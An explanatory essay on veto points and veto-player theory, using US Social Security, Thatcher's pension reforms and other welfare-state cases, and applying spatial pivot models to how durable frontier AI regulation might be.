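# Veto points and the durability of policy: from US social programs to AI governance

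## What veto points are and why they are said to protect social programs

A veto point is a stage in a decision process at which somebody can stop a proposal. The United States has many. A bill to change a federal program must get past committees, two chambers of Congress, a Senate rule that usually requires 60 votes out of 100, and the president. From the late 1970s on, conservative governments in several rich countries set out to shrink the welfare state (public pensions, health insurance, unemployment benefits and aid to the poor), but most of it survived. Political scientists have used veto points to explain why. If this explanation is right, it should also apply to other policies, including the new rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). A requirement that AI developers report accidents, for example, should last if many bodies must agree to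 repeal it.

The people and bodies who control these stages are veto players. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) defines them as the individual or collective decision-makers who must agree before the status quo, the policy now in force, can change. The only veto player in Greece is the parliament, while the United States has the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president. The status quo is normally the default, meaning what happens if nobody decides anything, but a law with an expiry date lapses unless it is renewed.

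Ellen Immergut points out in her handbook chapter *Political Institutions* (2010) that veto points don't stop a bill unless its opponents use them, which means holding one or having allies who do. When one party controls the White House and both chambers of Congress, some formal veto points stop being obstacles, though American parties are too loose for the three bodies to act entirely as one. Immergut therefore also counts only the veto points whose holders might oppose the government. On that count the United States averages 3.69 and has ranged from one to four. The United Kingdom has none, and Switzerland has one, the referendum.

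### The approvals a US law needs

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the path of an ordinary bill. With the courts and the states added, which come in after enactment, the list runs like this:

1. Committee. The chair picks the few bills that will get attention, and a majority of the committee must vote to send a bill on.
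2. The House. Majority party leaders generally decide what reaches the floor, and a simple majority passes most contested bills.
3. The Senate. On most questions no rule lets a simple majority end debate. Ending it takes a cloture vote, usually three-fifths of the Senate, or 60 senators.
4. Agreement between the chambers. Both must pass the same text, word for word.
5. The president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber, and rarely does.
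6. The courts, which can strike down all or part of a law once somebody sues.
7. The states, which run or help pay for many federal programs and can sometimes refuse to take part.

The count of seven depends on what is included. Tsebelis counts only three veto points in the United States because he leaves out committees and courts. Some veto points can also be bypassed. Senate leaders can place a bill directly on the calendar without sending it to committee, and reconciliation, a special budget procedure, lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending bills by simple majority. Comparing policies therefore requires counting veto points the same way each time.

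Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, so most bills die without a vote because a chair never schedules them. Committee scheduling protects existing policies more than any other part of the legislative process does.

### Pierson's claim

The political scientist Paul Pierson, in *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (1996), looked for structural change in the welfare states of Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden after the late 1970s. He counted three kinds of change as structural: a large shift toward means-tested benefits (those reserved for people below an income limit), a large transfer of responsibility to the private sector, and changes to benefit and eligibility rules drastic enough to create a different program. He found many small cuts but very little structural change.

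His conclusion gives several reasons and discusses veto points in only a few sentences. He writes that the welfare state is now the status quo, "with all the political advantages that this status confers." Non-decisions favor it, because a program already in law keeps paying benefits if politicians do nothing. Major change usually needs the consent of many actors, so radical reform will be difficult where institutions share power, as in Germany and the United States.

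Pierson's claim is narrower than people often take it to be. It concerns radical reform, so a decade of small cuts would not refute it. He also gives elections at least as much weight as institutions, because people who lose a benefit notice it, organize and punish whoever took it, while taxpayers who gain a little hardly react. He even doubts that governments facing few veto points would cut much more, since voters would know whom to blame.

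The argument from non-decisions also has a gap, because doing nothing preserves a law's text but not necessarily the program. If a benefit is not automatically adjusted for inflation, its value shrinks every year without a vote, and Pierson himself lists this among the less visible ways to cut. Later literature calls this drift, meaning that a policy's effect changes because circumstances change while its text does not. Veto points do not protect against drift, and they can make it worse by blocking updates to the law.

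### The same obstacles when programs were new

Scholars used veto points to explain why some countries never got social programs before anyone used them to explain why such programs survive. *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (Immergut 1990) compares health insurance in Sweden, France and Switzerland. As late as 1929, all three governments merely subsidized voluntary insurance run by mutual societies. By 1970, Sweden had compulsory national insurance and had put its hospital doctors on salary, France had national insurance and fee controls, and Switzerland was still subsidizing voluntary insurance. Doctors had opposed the reforms in all three countries.

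Immergut argues that political decisions pass through a series of arenas, and that a group's influence depends on whether it can reach one where a proposal can be blocked. Swedish doctors had no such arena, because a government with a stable majority in parliament could count on its bills passing. Differences in the doctors' own strength don't explain why the Swiss won the most. Swedish doctors were scarcer, which should have helped them bargain, and well over 90 percent of doctors in both countries belonged to their medical association. The Swiss also never went on strike.

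In Switzerland, opponents of a bill could force a referendum. In 1949 a bill for compulsory insurance for low earners, tied to a tuberculosis program, passed one chamber unanimously and the other with three votes against. The medical association, employers and farmers campaigned against it, and the voters rejected it. When the government tried again in 1961, it left out compulsory insurance and fee controls to avoid another referendum. Even the chiropractors, with nearly 400,000 signatures on a petition, got their treatments covered over the doctors' objections. Immergut later counted only one active veto point in Switzerland, but one that any organized group can use may constrain legislation more than three that only a party leader can use.

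France is the best evidence of the three because its institutions changed while the doctors stayed the same. Under the Fourth Republic, governments depended on unstable coalitions, and doctors and pharmacists held 5.8 percent of the seats in parliament, spread across the parties that every coalition needed. Attempts to control fees failed. The 1958 constitution then let the executive legislate by decree, and within two years de Gaulle's government had imposed fee controls and full-time salaried hospital practice. Majorities in both chambers backed bills to rewrite the fee rules, but the government ignored them.

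However, in 1948 Sweden's Social Democrats dropped a plan for a salaried national health service after a hostile press campaign in an election year, even though they had the seats to pass it. Sweden had no veto points, but fear of the voters stopped the plan as a veto point might have. This is close to Pierson's point about elections, and it is a reason for caution about explaining a policy's survival or failure only by counting the approvals it needs.

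Huber, Ragin and Stephens (1993), in *Social Democracy, Christian Democracy, Constitutional Structure, and the Welfare State*, tested the idea statistically across 17 rich democracies. They gave each country points for features that help a minority block legislation: up to two each for federalism, a strong second chamber and single-member electoral districts, and one each for a presidential (or Swiss-style collegial) executive and frequent referendums. They compared the totals with welfare spending from the mid-1950s to the 1980s, controlling for income, unemployment, the share of old people and which parties had governed. Each extra point was associated with social security benefits that were lower by about 0.5 to 0.7 percent of GDP, depending on the method.

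That is a sizable effect, but constitutions rarely change, so the result depends on differences among 17 countries, no matter how many years of data there are for each. The index also includes single-member districts, which are a way of electing legislators. They count as a means of blocking laws only on the indirect argument that they weaken party discipline and so make lobbying easier. Britain gets points for them, although Immergut finds no working veto point there.

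In *It's the Institutions, Stupid!*, published the year President Clinton's health plan collapsed, Steinmo and Watts (1994) blamed US institutions for the country's inability to pass comprehensive health care reform. Tsebelis used the same collapse as an example of three veto players blocking a large change while small ones remained possible. Congress did pass a large health law in 2010, so it would have been more accurate to say that the country seldom passes such reform than that it can't.

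### Who gains from stability

Supporters therefore need the same approvals to create a program that opponents later need to repeal it. This helps explain how the United States could be late to build a welfare state and also slow to dismantle it. Tsebelis notes that whether people like policy stability depends on whether they like the status quo. He calls this a tautology but is surprised by how often people ignore it. A senator who praises the 60-vote rule this year for saving a program may object to it next year for blocking an improvement to the same program.

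In practice, veto points do not affect expansion and cuts as equally as the rules suggest. Immergut's 2010 chapter finds disagreement in the later statistical work. Huber and Stephens, in a follow-up, found that blocking institutions clearly slowed the growth of social spending but had only a moderate effect on cuts, while Manfred Schmidt found that they slowed both. Several West European governments with many veto points reformed pensions anyway, perhaps because they had to negotiate broad agreement first and the agreement then held. Duane Swank has pointed to a slower effect that works against Pierson's claim. Veto points kept some welfare states small, so their programs have fewer loyal supporters and are easier to cut.

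### The route by which a policy can end

This argument assumes that the policy is a statute. Many policies are not, and most of the seven approvals do not apply to them. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?, & More from CRS*, written as the first Trump administration prepared to take over from Obama's, relayed the basic rule that how easily a new president can alter a policy depends on how an earlier government made it. The relevant count is the number of approvals needed to undo the policy.

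| Instrument | Who must agree to make it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Any later president, alone; in some cases Congress, by statute |
| Agency rule | The agency, after a formal rulemaking procedure | The agency, after the same kind of procedure; Congress; a court |
| Federal statute | House, Senate (usually with 60 votes) and president | The same bodies again; a court, if the law is unconstitutional |
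| State statute | The state's legislature and governor | The same bodies again; Congress, by preemption (federal law displacing state law); a court |
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | Disputed |
| Constitutional provision | Two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and three-quarters of the states | The same bodies again |

Executive orders, at the top of the table, have almost no protection. *Executive Orders*, another guide for Congress, explains that a later president can generally revoke any earlier order he disagrees with. Clinton reversed an order of his predecessor's in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's in February 2001, and Obama reversed Bush's in January 2009. Agency rules are somewhat more durable because federal law treats repealing a rule as rulemaking, so the agency must go through the procedure again. Congress can also overturn a rule,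 either through ordinary legislation or through the fast-track procedure of the Congressional Review Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*.

Treaties can be easier to leave than to join. The Constitution sets a high bar for joining one but doesn't say how to leave, as the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* notes, and presidents have claimed the power to withdraw on their own. In 2023 Congress tried to add a veto point to leaving NATO by barring the president from withdrawing without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) examines that law.

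Here, reversal means that a body with the power to do so repeals a policy or removes its main obligations. Lock-in means that a policy persists even though many of those it governs would now choose to change it. Veto points can cause lock-in because the players may all dislike a policy and still fail to agree on a replacement. The commitments that build up around a policy can also cause it. Pierson gives the example of public pensions, most of which use today's contributions to pay today's retirees. Under a switch to private accounts, one generation of workers would have to pay for its parents' retirement while saving for its own, and it would face that cost even if there were no veto points.

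Reversal of a frontier AI regime (the rules, the bodies that apply them and their enforcement powers) would mean that developers no longer had to do what the rules had required, such as publish safety plans or report serious incidents. Lock-in would mean that the rules stayed in force after companies, regulators and the public had largely come to think them wrong for the technology, either because nobody could assemble the votes to replace them or because everyone had built their procedures around them. Governments have so far relied mainly on US federal executive orders and agency action, statutes in states such as California and New York, and a European Union regulation. A president can quickly revoke an executive order. California's legislature can repeal a state statute, or Congress can preempt it, though an ordinary bill would usually need 60 votes in the Senate. Amending the EU regulation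 requires the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

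## How veto points limit policy change: the formal model

Anyone whose approval is required can stop a change, but whether they would want to depends on their preferences and the current policy. Tsebelis combined these factors in a simple geometric model, and Keith Krehbiel, a political scientist at Stanford, developed a similar one for the US Congress.

### The set of acceptable changes

The model represents the possible policies on a question as points on a line from 0 to 100. Each veto player has an ideal point, the policy it would choose if it could decide alone, and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to that point. If a player's ideal point is 40 and the status quo is 60, the player will accept any policy between 20 and 60, because each is closer to its ideal than the status quo, which is 20 points away.

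A second player, at 55, accepts only policies between 50 and 60. Since both players must agree, only that narrower range remains. A third player, at 70, would accept only an increase, to somewhere between 60 and 80. No policy falls in all three ranges, so the status quo stays. Tsebelis calls the set of policies that can defeat the status quo its winset. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it.

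Moving the players apart also shrinks the set of policy changes they would all accept. Three players at 45, 50 and 55 block each other only when the current policy lies between 45 and 55, because from anywhere else they all want to move it in the same direction. Two players at 20 and 80 block each other anywhere between 20 and 80. The system with fewer players is therefore more rigid, which is the main reason a count of veto points alone can mislead.

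Many laws raise more than one question. An AI law, for example, might vary in how strict it is and in how much it leaves to the states. To model two questions, Tsebelis replaces the line with a plane. He draws a circle centered on each player's ideal point that passes through the status quo. Each player prefers any policy inside its circle to the status quo, and the winset is the area where all the circles overlap. He uses the size of that area as a rough measure of how much change a political system can produce.

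Under the same constitution, the same body can count as one veto player or as several. Tsebelis imagines a parliament of five equal parties. If any three can combine to pass a bill, no party is indispensable, and the parliament is one veto player with many possible majorities. If three parties instead form a stable government and pass everything together, each of them can block a bill, and the winset shrinks to the overlap of their three circles.

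In 1987 the Single European Act made policy easier to change in the European Union. Member governments had by custom decided unanimously, so each was a veto player. The act let them decide by qualified majority (a required share of the votes larger than half), and within five years they had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market. The governments had adopted the new rule partly because they wanted the single market, so the rule was not the only cause. Tsebelis also compared labor legislation in sixteen European countries and found fewer significant laws where the veto players were further apart ideologically.

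### The absorption rule

A veto player whose ideal point lies between those of two others adds no further limit on policy change. If players at 20 and 80 both prefer some new policy to the status quo, a player at 50 must prefer it too. Tsebelis says that the outer players absorb the one in the middle.

He proves the rule by contradiction. Suppose all the outer players preferred a proposal to the status quo and the middle player did not. A line halfway between the proposal and the status quo separates the players closer to one from those closer to the other. The outer players would then all be on one side and the middle player on the other, so the middle player would not be in the middle. The proof works for any number of policy questions.

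In France in the 1980s, for example, President Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority in parliament and refused to sign its government's ordinances. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Under a president from its own side, it would have made no political difference whether the majority used ordinances or laws, because the majority would have absorbed the president.

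The rule also supports Immergut's practice of leaving out veto points whose holders side with the government. Tsebelis still counts three veto players in the United States when one party controls all of them, but he treats their policy positions as closer together than when the parties split control.

Requiring another approval therefore protects a policy only if it adds someone whose views are more extreme than those of the existing players. For example, requiring an expert commission's approval before Congress could weaken an AI law would add no protection if the commission's views fell between those of the president and the senators who can already block a bill.

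### Pivots and the gridlock interval

In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Krehbiel models individual legislators rather than whole chambers. He argues that the decisive vote on a bill is the one that ends a filibuster (the use of extended debate to block a vote) or overrides a veto, rather than the one that completes a simple majority. The legislator who casts that vote is a pivot.

In this example, the 100 senators are numbered by how many AI rules they want, from fewest to most, and the president wants few. A bill to weaken the rules needs 60 votes to end debate, so its supporters must win over senator 60, the filibuster pivot, who could otherwise join the 40 senators above to keep the debate going. A bill to strengthen the rules would face a veto, which takes 67 votes to override. The 67th vote, counting down from senator 100, belongs to senator 34, the veto pivot.

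The policies between these two senators make up the gridlock interval. The filibuster pivot blocks attempts to lower a policy in that range, and the president and the veto pivot block attempts to raise it. Brady and Volden's *Revolving Gridlock* (1998) builds on Krehbiel's theory and adds two refinements. If the president is more moderate than the veto pivot, the interval ends at the president's position, since a bill that satisfies the president needs no override. The House has a veto pivot but no filibuster, and the chamber whose veto pivot is further from the center sets the limit.

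When a new president comes from the other party, the veto and filibuster pivots switch sides. After Bill Clinton replaced George H. W. Bush in 1993, Congress could take up liberal bills that Bush's vetoes had held back, but they now needed the support of a filibuster pivot on the conservative side. That pivot stopped or weakened many of Clinton's early proposals, including a jobs spending program.

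Magazinnik's MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process* sets out the order of moves. The median legislator, whose views fall in the middle of the legislature, proposes a bill or accepts the status quo. The filibuster pivot decides whether to let debate end, the president signs or vetoes, and Congress can try to override a veto. Everybody can foresee the later moves, so the median legislator has little reason to propose a bill that will die. The power to veto can thus shape laws even when no bill is vetoed. Cameron reports in *The Presidential Veto* that presidents vetoed only about 2 percent of the bills Congress passed between 1945 and 1992, though the rate reached 20 percent for very important bills when different parties controlled Congress and the White House.

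Krehbiel (1996), in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, concluded that gridlock should occur whether or not one party controls both branches. Tsebelis used the same reasoning to explain why David Mayhew had counted about as many significant laws under divided government as under unified government. The minority party nearly always has enough senators to sustain a filibuster, so most major bills need votes from both parties even under unified government.

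The theory also implies that Congress passes fewer laws when the gridlock interval is wider. Gray and Jenkins (2017), in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, note that earlier research found no strong support for this. They separated landmark laws that involved ideological preferences from those that did not. When the interval was wide, Congress passed fewer of the ideological laws, as the theory predicts, but more of the others. Whether the theory fits AI rules will therefore depend partly on how much those rules divide legislators along the usual ideological lines.

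Brady and Volden's main illustration is the federal minimum wage, which reached $3.35 an hour in 1981. For years it stayed there, because liberal senators could filibuster any cut and President Reagan could veto any increase, while inflation reduced its purchasing power. By 1989 the wage had fallen below what even fairly conservative legislators wanted. Brady and Volden put the veto pivot's preferred wage at $4.00. That legislator would accept anything up to $4.65, which is as far above $4.00 as $3.35 is below it, so the new wage should have been between $4.00 and $4.65.

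Bush supported $4.25, and the Senate voted for $4.55. Bush vetoed the bill, the House failed to override him, and a law passed later that year raised the minimum wage to $4.25 in two steps. The result was within the predicted range, but the failed override is hard to reconcile with the model, because a pivot at $4.00 should have preferred $4.55 to the existing $3.35. Some legislators may have expected a veto to lead to a bill they liked better, as it did. Cameron calls this sequential veto bargaining and finds that it happens mostly with the most important legislation. Congress usually gives up after a veto of a less important bill.

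### A worked example with AI rules

This example places the players at hypothetical positions on a scale from 0 (no AI rules) to 100 (strict licensing of developers). The president is at 20, the veto pivot in both chambers at 30, the Senate median at 50, the House median at 55 and the filibuster pivot at 65. The table shows the policies each player would prefer to a status quo of 60 and to a status quo of 0.

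| Player | Ideal point | Prefers to 60 | Prefers to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 20 | Anything below 60 | Between 0 and 40 |
| Veto pivot | 30 | Between 0 and 60 | Between 0 and 60 |
| Senate median | 50 | Between 40 and 60 | Between 0 and 100 |
| House median | 55 | Between 50 and 60 | Anything above 0 |
| Filibuster pivot | 65 | Between 60 and 70 | Anything above 0 |

Suppose first that a statute already sets the rules at 60. The president and the median members of both chambers all want a weaker law, but the filibuster pivot and the 40 senators above the pivot do not, and they can prevent a vote. Nobody can strengthen the law either, because majorities in both chambers oppose that. The statute stays at 60 because it lies within the gridlock interval, which runs from 30 to 65.

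If Congress can use a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, the filibuster pivot can no longer block a bill. The House median is then the hardest to satisfy, but will accept any cut that stops above 50, so the law can fall almost that far. It would probably stop at 55 if the House wrote the bill and the Senate could only accept or reject it. Full repeal would still fail, since both medians are much closer to 60 than to 0.

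An executive order at 60 has no such protection, because the president can revoke it and issue another at 20 without anyone's agreement. But an order at 20 lies below the veto pivot, who would prefer any law between 20 and 40, so Congress could pass one at just under 40 and override the veto. A president who expected this would do better to stop at 30, inside the gridlock interval, where no bill could displace the order. If Congress is unlikely to find time for a bill, the president can go to 20.

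With no law in place, the status quo is 0, and a player accepts anything up to twice its ideal point. The veto pivot at 30 will therefore vote for any rules up to just under 60, and Congress can enact them over the president's veto. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) uses this acceptance condition in a version of a bargaining model that Romer and Rosenthal published in 1978.

Congress would have little reason to go that far. *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design* (Miller 2017) shows that a legislature can pass the median member's favorite bill whenever the veto pivot is more than halfway from the status quo to the median. The pivot here is at 30, past the halfway points of 25 for the Senate and 27.5 for the House, so the likely result is a law between 50 and 55. If the pivot were at 20, the limit would be just under 40, and Congress would pass a bill as close to that limit as it could.

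In this example, a strong law is harder to pass when a weak law is already in place than when there is no law. Congress can move from 0 to 50 in one step, but it can't strengthen the rules at all from 35, because the veto pivot prefers 35 to anything higher. Supporters of strict rules who accept a modest statute as a first step may be unable to strengthen it until the pivots change.

Very strict laws are vulnerable too. If the statute stood at 75, the filibuster pivot would accept a cut to just above 55. At 90, the pivot would accept a cut to the range between the two medians. As Magazinnik explains, a more extreme status quo allows a larger move in the opposite direction. A law's supporters may therefore keep more of it over time if they ask for less at the start.

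### Independent and correlated approvals

The spatial model assumes that everybody's preferences are known. When they aren't, a simple approach is to give each approval a probability and multiply. If repealing a law takes five independent approvals, each with a one-half chance, an attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, about 3 percent. The risk to the law grows with repeated attempts. If opponents try once a year for ten years, and the attempts are also independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰, or about 27 percent.

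These figures assume that the approvals are independent, which they seldom are in politics. If all five players always agree, perhaps because they belong to one disciplined party, the first yes guarantees the other four, and the chance per attempt is 50 percent. This is the probabilistic version of the absorption rule. Weaker agreement also raises the chance of success. If the first approval has a one-half chance and each later one has a 90 percent chance given the earlier ones, an attempt succeeds about 33 percent of the time, about ten times as often as with independent approvals.

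The ten-year figure also assumes that each year's attempt is independent of the others. The members of Congress and the president mostly stay the same between elections, so a second attempt in the same Congress may add little to the chance of success. A decade contains five two-year Congresses, and counting one independent attempt for each lowers the figure from 27 percent to about 15 percent.

Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky multiplied probabilities in the same way in their book *Implementation*, which made the success of any federal program look paradoxical. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, replied that their proof depended on its assumptions and that the probabilities had no empirical basis. The one-half chances used here also have no empirical basis. The arithmetic shows how much agreement among the players can matter, but it can't estimate how long a real law will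 last.

Players can also block policy change by agreeing to vote against it together. Ali (2026), in *Why fragmented parliaments stop passing legislation*, simulated a parliament in which no parties could form a governing majority. When members voted according to their own preferences, 46.4 percent of bills passed, compared with 0.05 percent when they voted together as an opposition bloc. The exact rates mean little because the simulated parliament had only 24 members and followed rules that Ali chose, but the two versions required the same formal approvals and differed only in how members behaved.

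### What the model leaves out

In Krehbiel's model, the median legislator proposes a bill and the floor can amend it freely. In practice, committee chairs and party leaders decide which bills reach the floor. In the example with no law at 0, suppose a committee chair expects any AI bill to leave the floor at 50. A chair whose ideal point is below 25 is closer to 0 than to 50 and will not schedule the bill, even though two-thirds of both chambers would vote for it. In Ali's simulation of a presidential system, the power of committees to stop bills affected the passage rate more than any other factor, including party discipline.

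Control of the agenda also affects which of several acceptable policies becomes law. Tsebelis shows that a player who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will choose the acceptable policy closest to its own ideal. He therefore considers Congress stronger in legislation than the president, who can't rewrite a bill before signing it. Volden and Wiseman point out that pivot models treat all policymakers as equally able to move a proposal past the obstacles, although some are far more effective than others.

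Public opinion enters the model only through the players' ideal points, which stay fixed during bargaining but can move with elections and changes in constituents' views. In the example, an election that moved the filibuster pivot from 65 to 55 would expose the statute at 60 to the same cut it would face under the simple-majority procedure. Opinion can also change a legislator's vote before an election. In 1988, Republican senator John Chafee faced a difficult race in Rhode Island, a largely Democratic state where most people supported a higher minimum wage. He voted to end his party's filibuster against an increase, but the motion fell seven votes short.

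Politicians may also care more about what voters see than about the resulting policy. Cameron describes "blame game" vetoes, in which Congress sends the president a popular bill hoping that he will veto it and voters will blame him. He gives the family leave bill that Bush vetoed as the usual example. The basic model can't explain such a bill, because it assumes that legislators care only about the final policy. It also leaves out how strongly people feel, which is central to Pierson's account of social programs.

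For questions about durability, the model's largest omission is policy change without legislation. One form is drift, as with the minimum wage in the 1980s. Agencies and courts can also change what a law does, and Tsebelis argues that they have more freedom to do so when there are many veto players, because the legislature has trouble overruling them. In the example, an agency could enforce a statute set at 60 so loosely that it worked like a statute at 35. A court might correct this, but Congress could not, because 35 is also inside the gridlock interval.

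Tsebelis applies the same argument to the European Court of Justice, which did much to advance European integration while member governments needed unanimity to legislate. Its role declined after they adopted qualified majority voting. He also attributes the US Supreme Court's leading part in school desegregation and abortion rights partly to the difficulty of legislating on either issue.

The veto can protect executive action as well as old laws. In 2008 Congress passed a bill to stop agencies from waterboarding, an interrogation method widely regarded as torture, which the CIA had used at President George W. Bush's direction. Bush vetoed the bill, and Congress failed to override him. Cameron uses the case to show how a president can establish a policy without Congress and then defend it with the support of only one-third of one chamber plus one, which is enough to sustain a veto.

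## Public pensions under Reagan, Thatcher and Bush

In 1935 Congress passed the bill creating Social Security, the US public pension, by 372 votes to 33 in the House and 77 to 6 in the Senate. President Franklin Roosevelt signed it, and the Supreme Court upheld it two years later. Anyone who wanted to cut the program afterwards again needed the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. Ronald Reagan tried in 1981 and George W. Bush in 2005. In between, Margaret Thatcher tried to cut public pensions in Britain, where she needed little more than her own party's majority in Parliament.

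### Reagan's proposal and the 1983 law

When Reagan took office, Republicans had just won the Senate for the first time since the 1950s. Democrats still held the House, but Pierson recounts that enough southern Democrats voted with the Republicans to cut housing aid, welfare payments and unemployment insurance in Reagan's first year.

In May 1981 the Reagan administration proposed cutting Social Security benefits for people who retired at 62 from 80 percent of a full pension to 55 percent, starting the following January. A worker a few months from retirement would have lost almost a third of the expected pension. Eight days later the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against the cut, and the plan went no further. Opponents did not need a filibuster or the Democratic majority in the House to stop it, because the president's own party also opposed the cut.

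Congress did remove some smaller Social Security benefits that year. It phased out payments to college students whose parent had died, retired or become disabled. It also abolished a minimum pension, but within months restored it for people already receiving it.

By 1983, Social Security needed a new law to keep paying pensions in full and on time. The program can pay only what its trust funds hold, and the retirement fund was going to run short that summer. Reagan and congressional leaders had appointed a bipartisan commission, and its proposals became the basis of a law that passed easily. The law delayed an inflation adjustment by six months, brought forward payroll tax increases and taxed part of the pensions of better-off retirees. The House added a gradual rise in the full retirement age from 65 to 67.

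That last change cut the same benefit that Reagan had tried to cut in 1981. People who turned 62 in 2022 or later get 70 percent of a full pension if they retire at that age. The reduction is less than half as deep as the one Reagan proposed, and it took full effect almost four decades after the vote instead of within eight months. According to Pierson, the law was moderate because the Republicans refused to act without the Democrats. They wanted to share the blame, so they had to offer terms the program's defenders could accept.

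### Thatcher and the earnings-related pension

Britain had two public pensions. Everyone with enough contributions received a flat-rate basic pension, and since the 1970s employees without a workplace scheme had also built up rights in the State Earnings-Related Pension Scheme, or SERPS. Thatcher's government needed a majority in the House of Commons to change either, and after the 1983 election it had a very large one. The House of Lords could delay a bill but not block it permanently.

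Giuliano Bonoli, in a 2001 book that Pierson edited, follows the reform from its start. Norman Fowler, the minister responsible, chaired the inquiry and filled it with other ministers, people from the insurance industry and experts. In 1985 he proposed to phase out SERPS and have employees save in private personal pensions instead. The unions and the Labour Party objected, and so did the main employers' organization and the finance ministry. Employers would have had to pay for current SERPS pensions and for their workers' new private ones. The government would have lost contributions at once while still owing pensions to people who had already earned them.

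Fowler retreated, and the Social Security Act 1986 kept SERPS but reduced its future pensions and gave people an incentive to leave it. By 1993 about 5 million employees had bought personal pensions, and some 4 million of them had been in SERPS. Bonoli therefore considers the outcome close to what the government had wanted. He also notes that the government made concessions mainly to employers, who were its allies, and hardly any to the unions.

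The government also made the basic pension less generous by changing how it rose each year, which saved little at first but a great deal later. Thatcher achieved less in other areas. Her government sold about 1.5 million public homes to their tenants, which was popular because the buyers gained from it, but she repeatedly dropped plans to restructure the National Health Service after they caused an outcry.

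### Pierson's four countries

Pierson chose his four countries because they differed in the features that scholars had used to explain the growth of welfare states. Britain and Sweden concentrated power in the national government, while Germany and the United States divided it. Unions had lost much more strength in Britain than in Germany, with British membership falling from over 55 percent of workers in 1979 to 35 percent in 1993. Germany also had severe budget trouble after unification, as did Sweden after 1990.

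He compared spending and then examined the reforms themselves, since spending figures don't show cuts that take effect years later, and they can rise simply because more people are out of work. The table gives part of his evidence. Trend GDP is what the economy would produce without booms and recessions.

| Country | Power | Social security transfers, share of GDP, 1980 and 1990 | Pensions, share of trend GDP, 1979 and 1990 |
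|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Concentrated | 11.7% and 12.2% | 6.7% and 6.5% |
| Sweden | Concentrated | 17.6% and 19.7% | 11.0% and 11.5% |
| Germany | Divided | 16.6% and 15.3% | 12.7% and 11.2% |
| United States | Divided | 10.9% and 10.8% (1989) | 6.9% and 7.0% (1989) |

Pension spending fell most in Germany, where the government had sought agreement with unions, employers and the opposition. All the main parties except the Greens backed the German pension law of 1989, which lowered pensions slightly, raised the retirement age and increased contributions. If fewer veto points led to deeper cuts, spending should have fallen most in Britain and Sweden.

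Sweden was perhaps the hardest test. Within four years its budget went from the largest surplus among the rich democracies to the largest deficit. The center-right coalition that governed from 1991 to 1994 cut unemployment benefits from 90 to 80 percent of former pay and raised the retirement age by a year, but it kept the structure of the programs. It lost the 1994 election to the Social Democrats, who had promised to reduce the deficit mainly through taxes.

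Comparing four countries can show that concentrated power doesn't guarantee deep cuts, but not how much it contributes to them. Besides concentrated power, Britain had the most determined government and the most divided opposition of the four. Pierson acknowledges that Stephens, Huber and Ray, who compared many more countries statistically, rated Thatcher's success higher than he did.

### Concentrated power and concentrated blame

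Pierson developed his argument about blame with Kent Weaver, another political scientist. A government that faces few veto points can pass cuts more easily, but it can't escape the blame. Where power is divided, reformers have more trouble passing anything, but they can blame Congress, the states or the other party. Pierson treats the relative strength of these opposing effects as an empirical question.

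Bonoli suggests that fear of blame should matter most when an election is near, the opposition is ready to govern, and losing a few votes would mean losing many seats. The United States meets all these conditions because it votes for Congress every two years. Thatcher was safer in the mid-1980s because the votes against her were split between two opposition groups. But her poll tax, a flat local tax that Pierson sees partly as an attack on local social spending, was so unpopular that it helped drive her from office in 1990.

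In 1993 France's conservative prime minister, Édouard Balladur, was governing alongside a Socialist president and hoped to win the presidency himself. He negotiated a pension reform for private-sector employees that raised the contributions required for a full pension from 37.5 years to 40 and based the pension on their best 25 years of pay instead of the best 10. In return, the government created a tax-financed fund for minimum pensions and similar benefits, which the unions had long demanded. The unions disliked the cuts but did not strike.

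Two years later conservatives held both the presidency and parliament. The new prime minister, Alain Juppé, announced similar cuts for public employees without negotiating, along with measures that weakened the unions' role in running social insurance. He withdrew the pension cuts after some of the largest protests since 1968, even though a similar reform had passed when power was divided. But public employees, unlike the workers affected by the earlier reform, could stop the trains, and the unions were defending their own position as well as pensions.

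Swiss governments, by contrast, risked defeat in a referendum, which any group could force by collecting 50,000 signatures. In 1995 voters nevertheless accepted a rise in women's retirement age from 62 to 64. The same bill gave parents pension credits for raising children and split contributions equally between spouses. The Social Democrats wanted these changes enough to stay out of the unions' campaign against the bill. In 1997 voters narrowly rejected a cut in unemployment benefits that came with no such concessions. Bonoli concludes that governments can save more money by imposing cuts than by negotiating them, but fail more often.

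### How an established program gains defenders

"Policy feedback" is political scientists' term for the effect of an existing policy on later politics. Social Security created a large group of people who depended on it, and organizations formed to represent them. By the late 1980s the American Association of Retired Persons had 28 million members and a staff of 1,300, more than 100 of whom worked on legislation. Pierson argues that such groups appeared because of the welfare state and did not build it, and that this is why social programs could survive the decline of the unions and left-wing parties that had created them.

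Voters also react more strongly to losses than to gains. In psychological experiments, people take greater risks to avoid becoming worse off than to become better off. American election studies found that disliking a candidate affects whether and how people vote more than liking one does. This stronger reaction to losses adds to the advantage that a program's beneficiaries already have over the many taxpayers who would each save a little. Polls in all four of Pierson's countries fit this account. Support for social spending dipped when the economy was weak and recovered as soon as governments began serious cuts.

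Most AI rules would create the opposite pattern. A law that makes developers report accidents imposes costs on a few companies that know what they pay and spreads its benefits across a public that may never notice them. By Pierson's reasoning, organized pressure would more often favor repeal.

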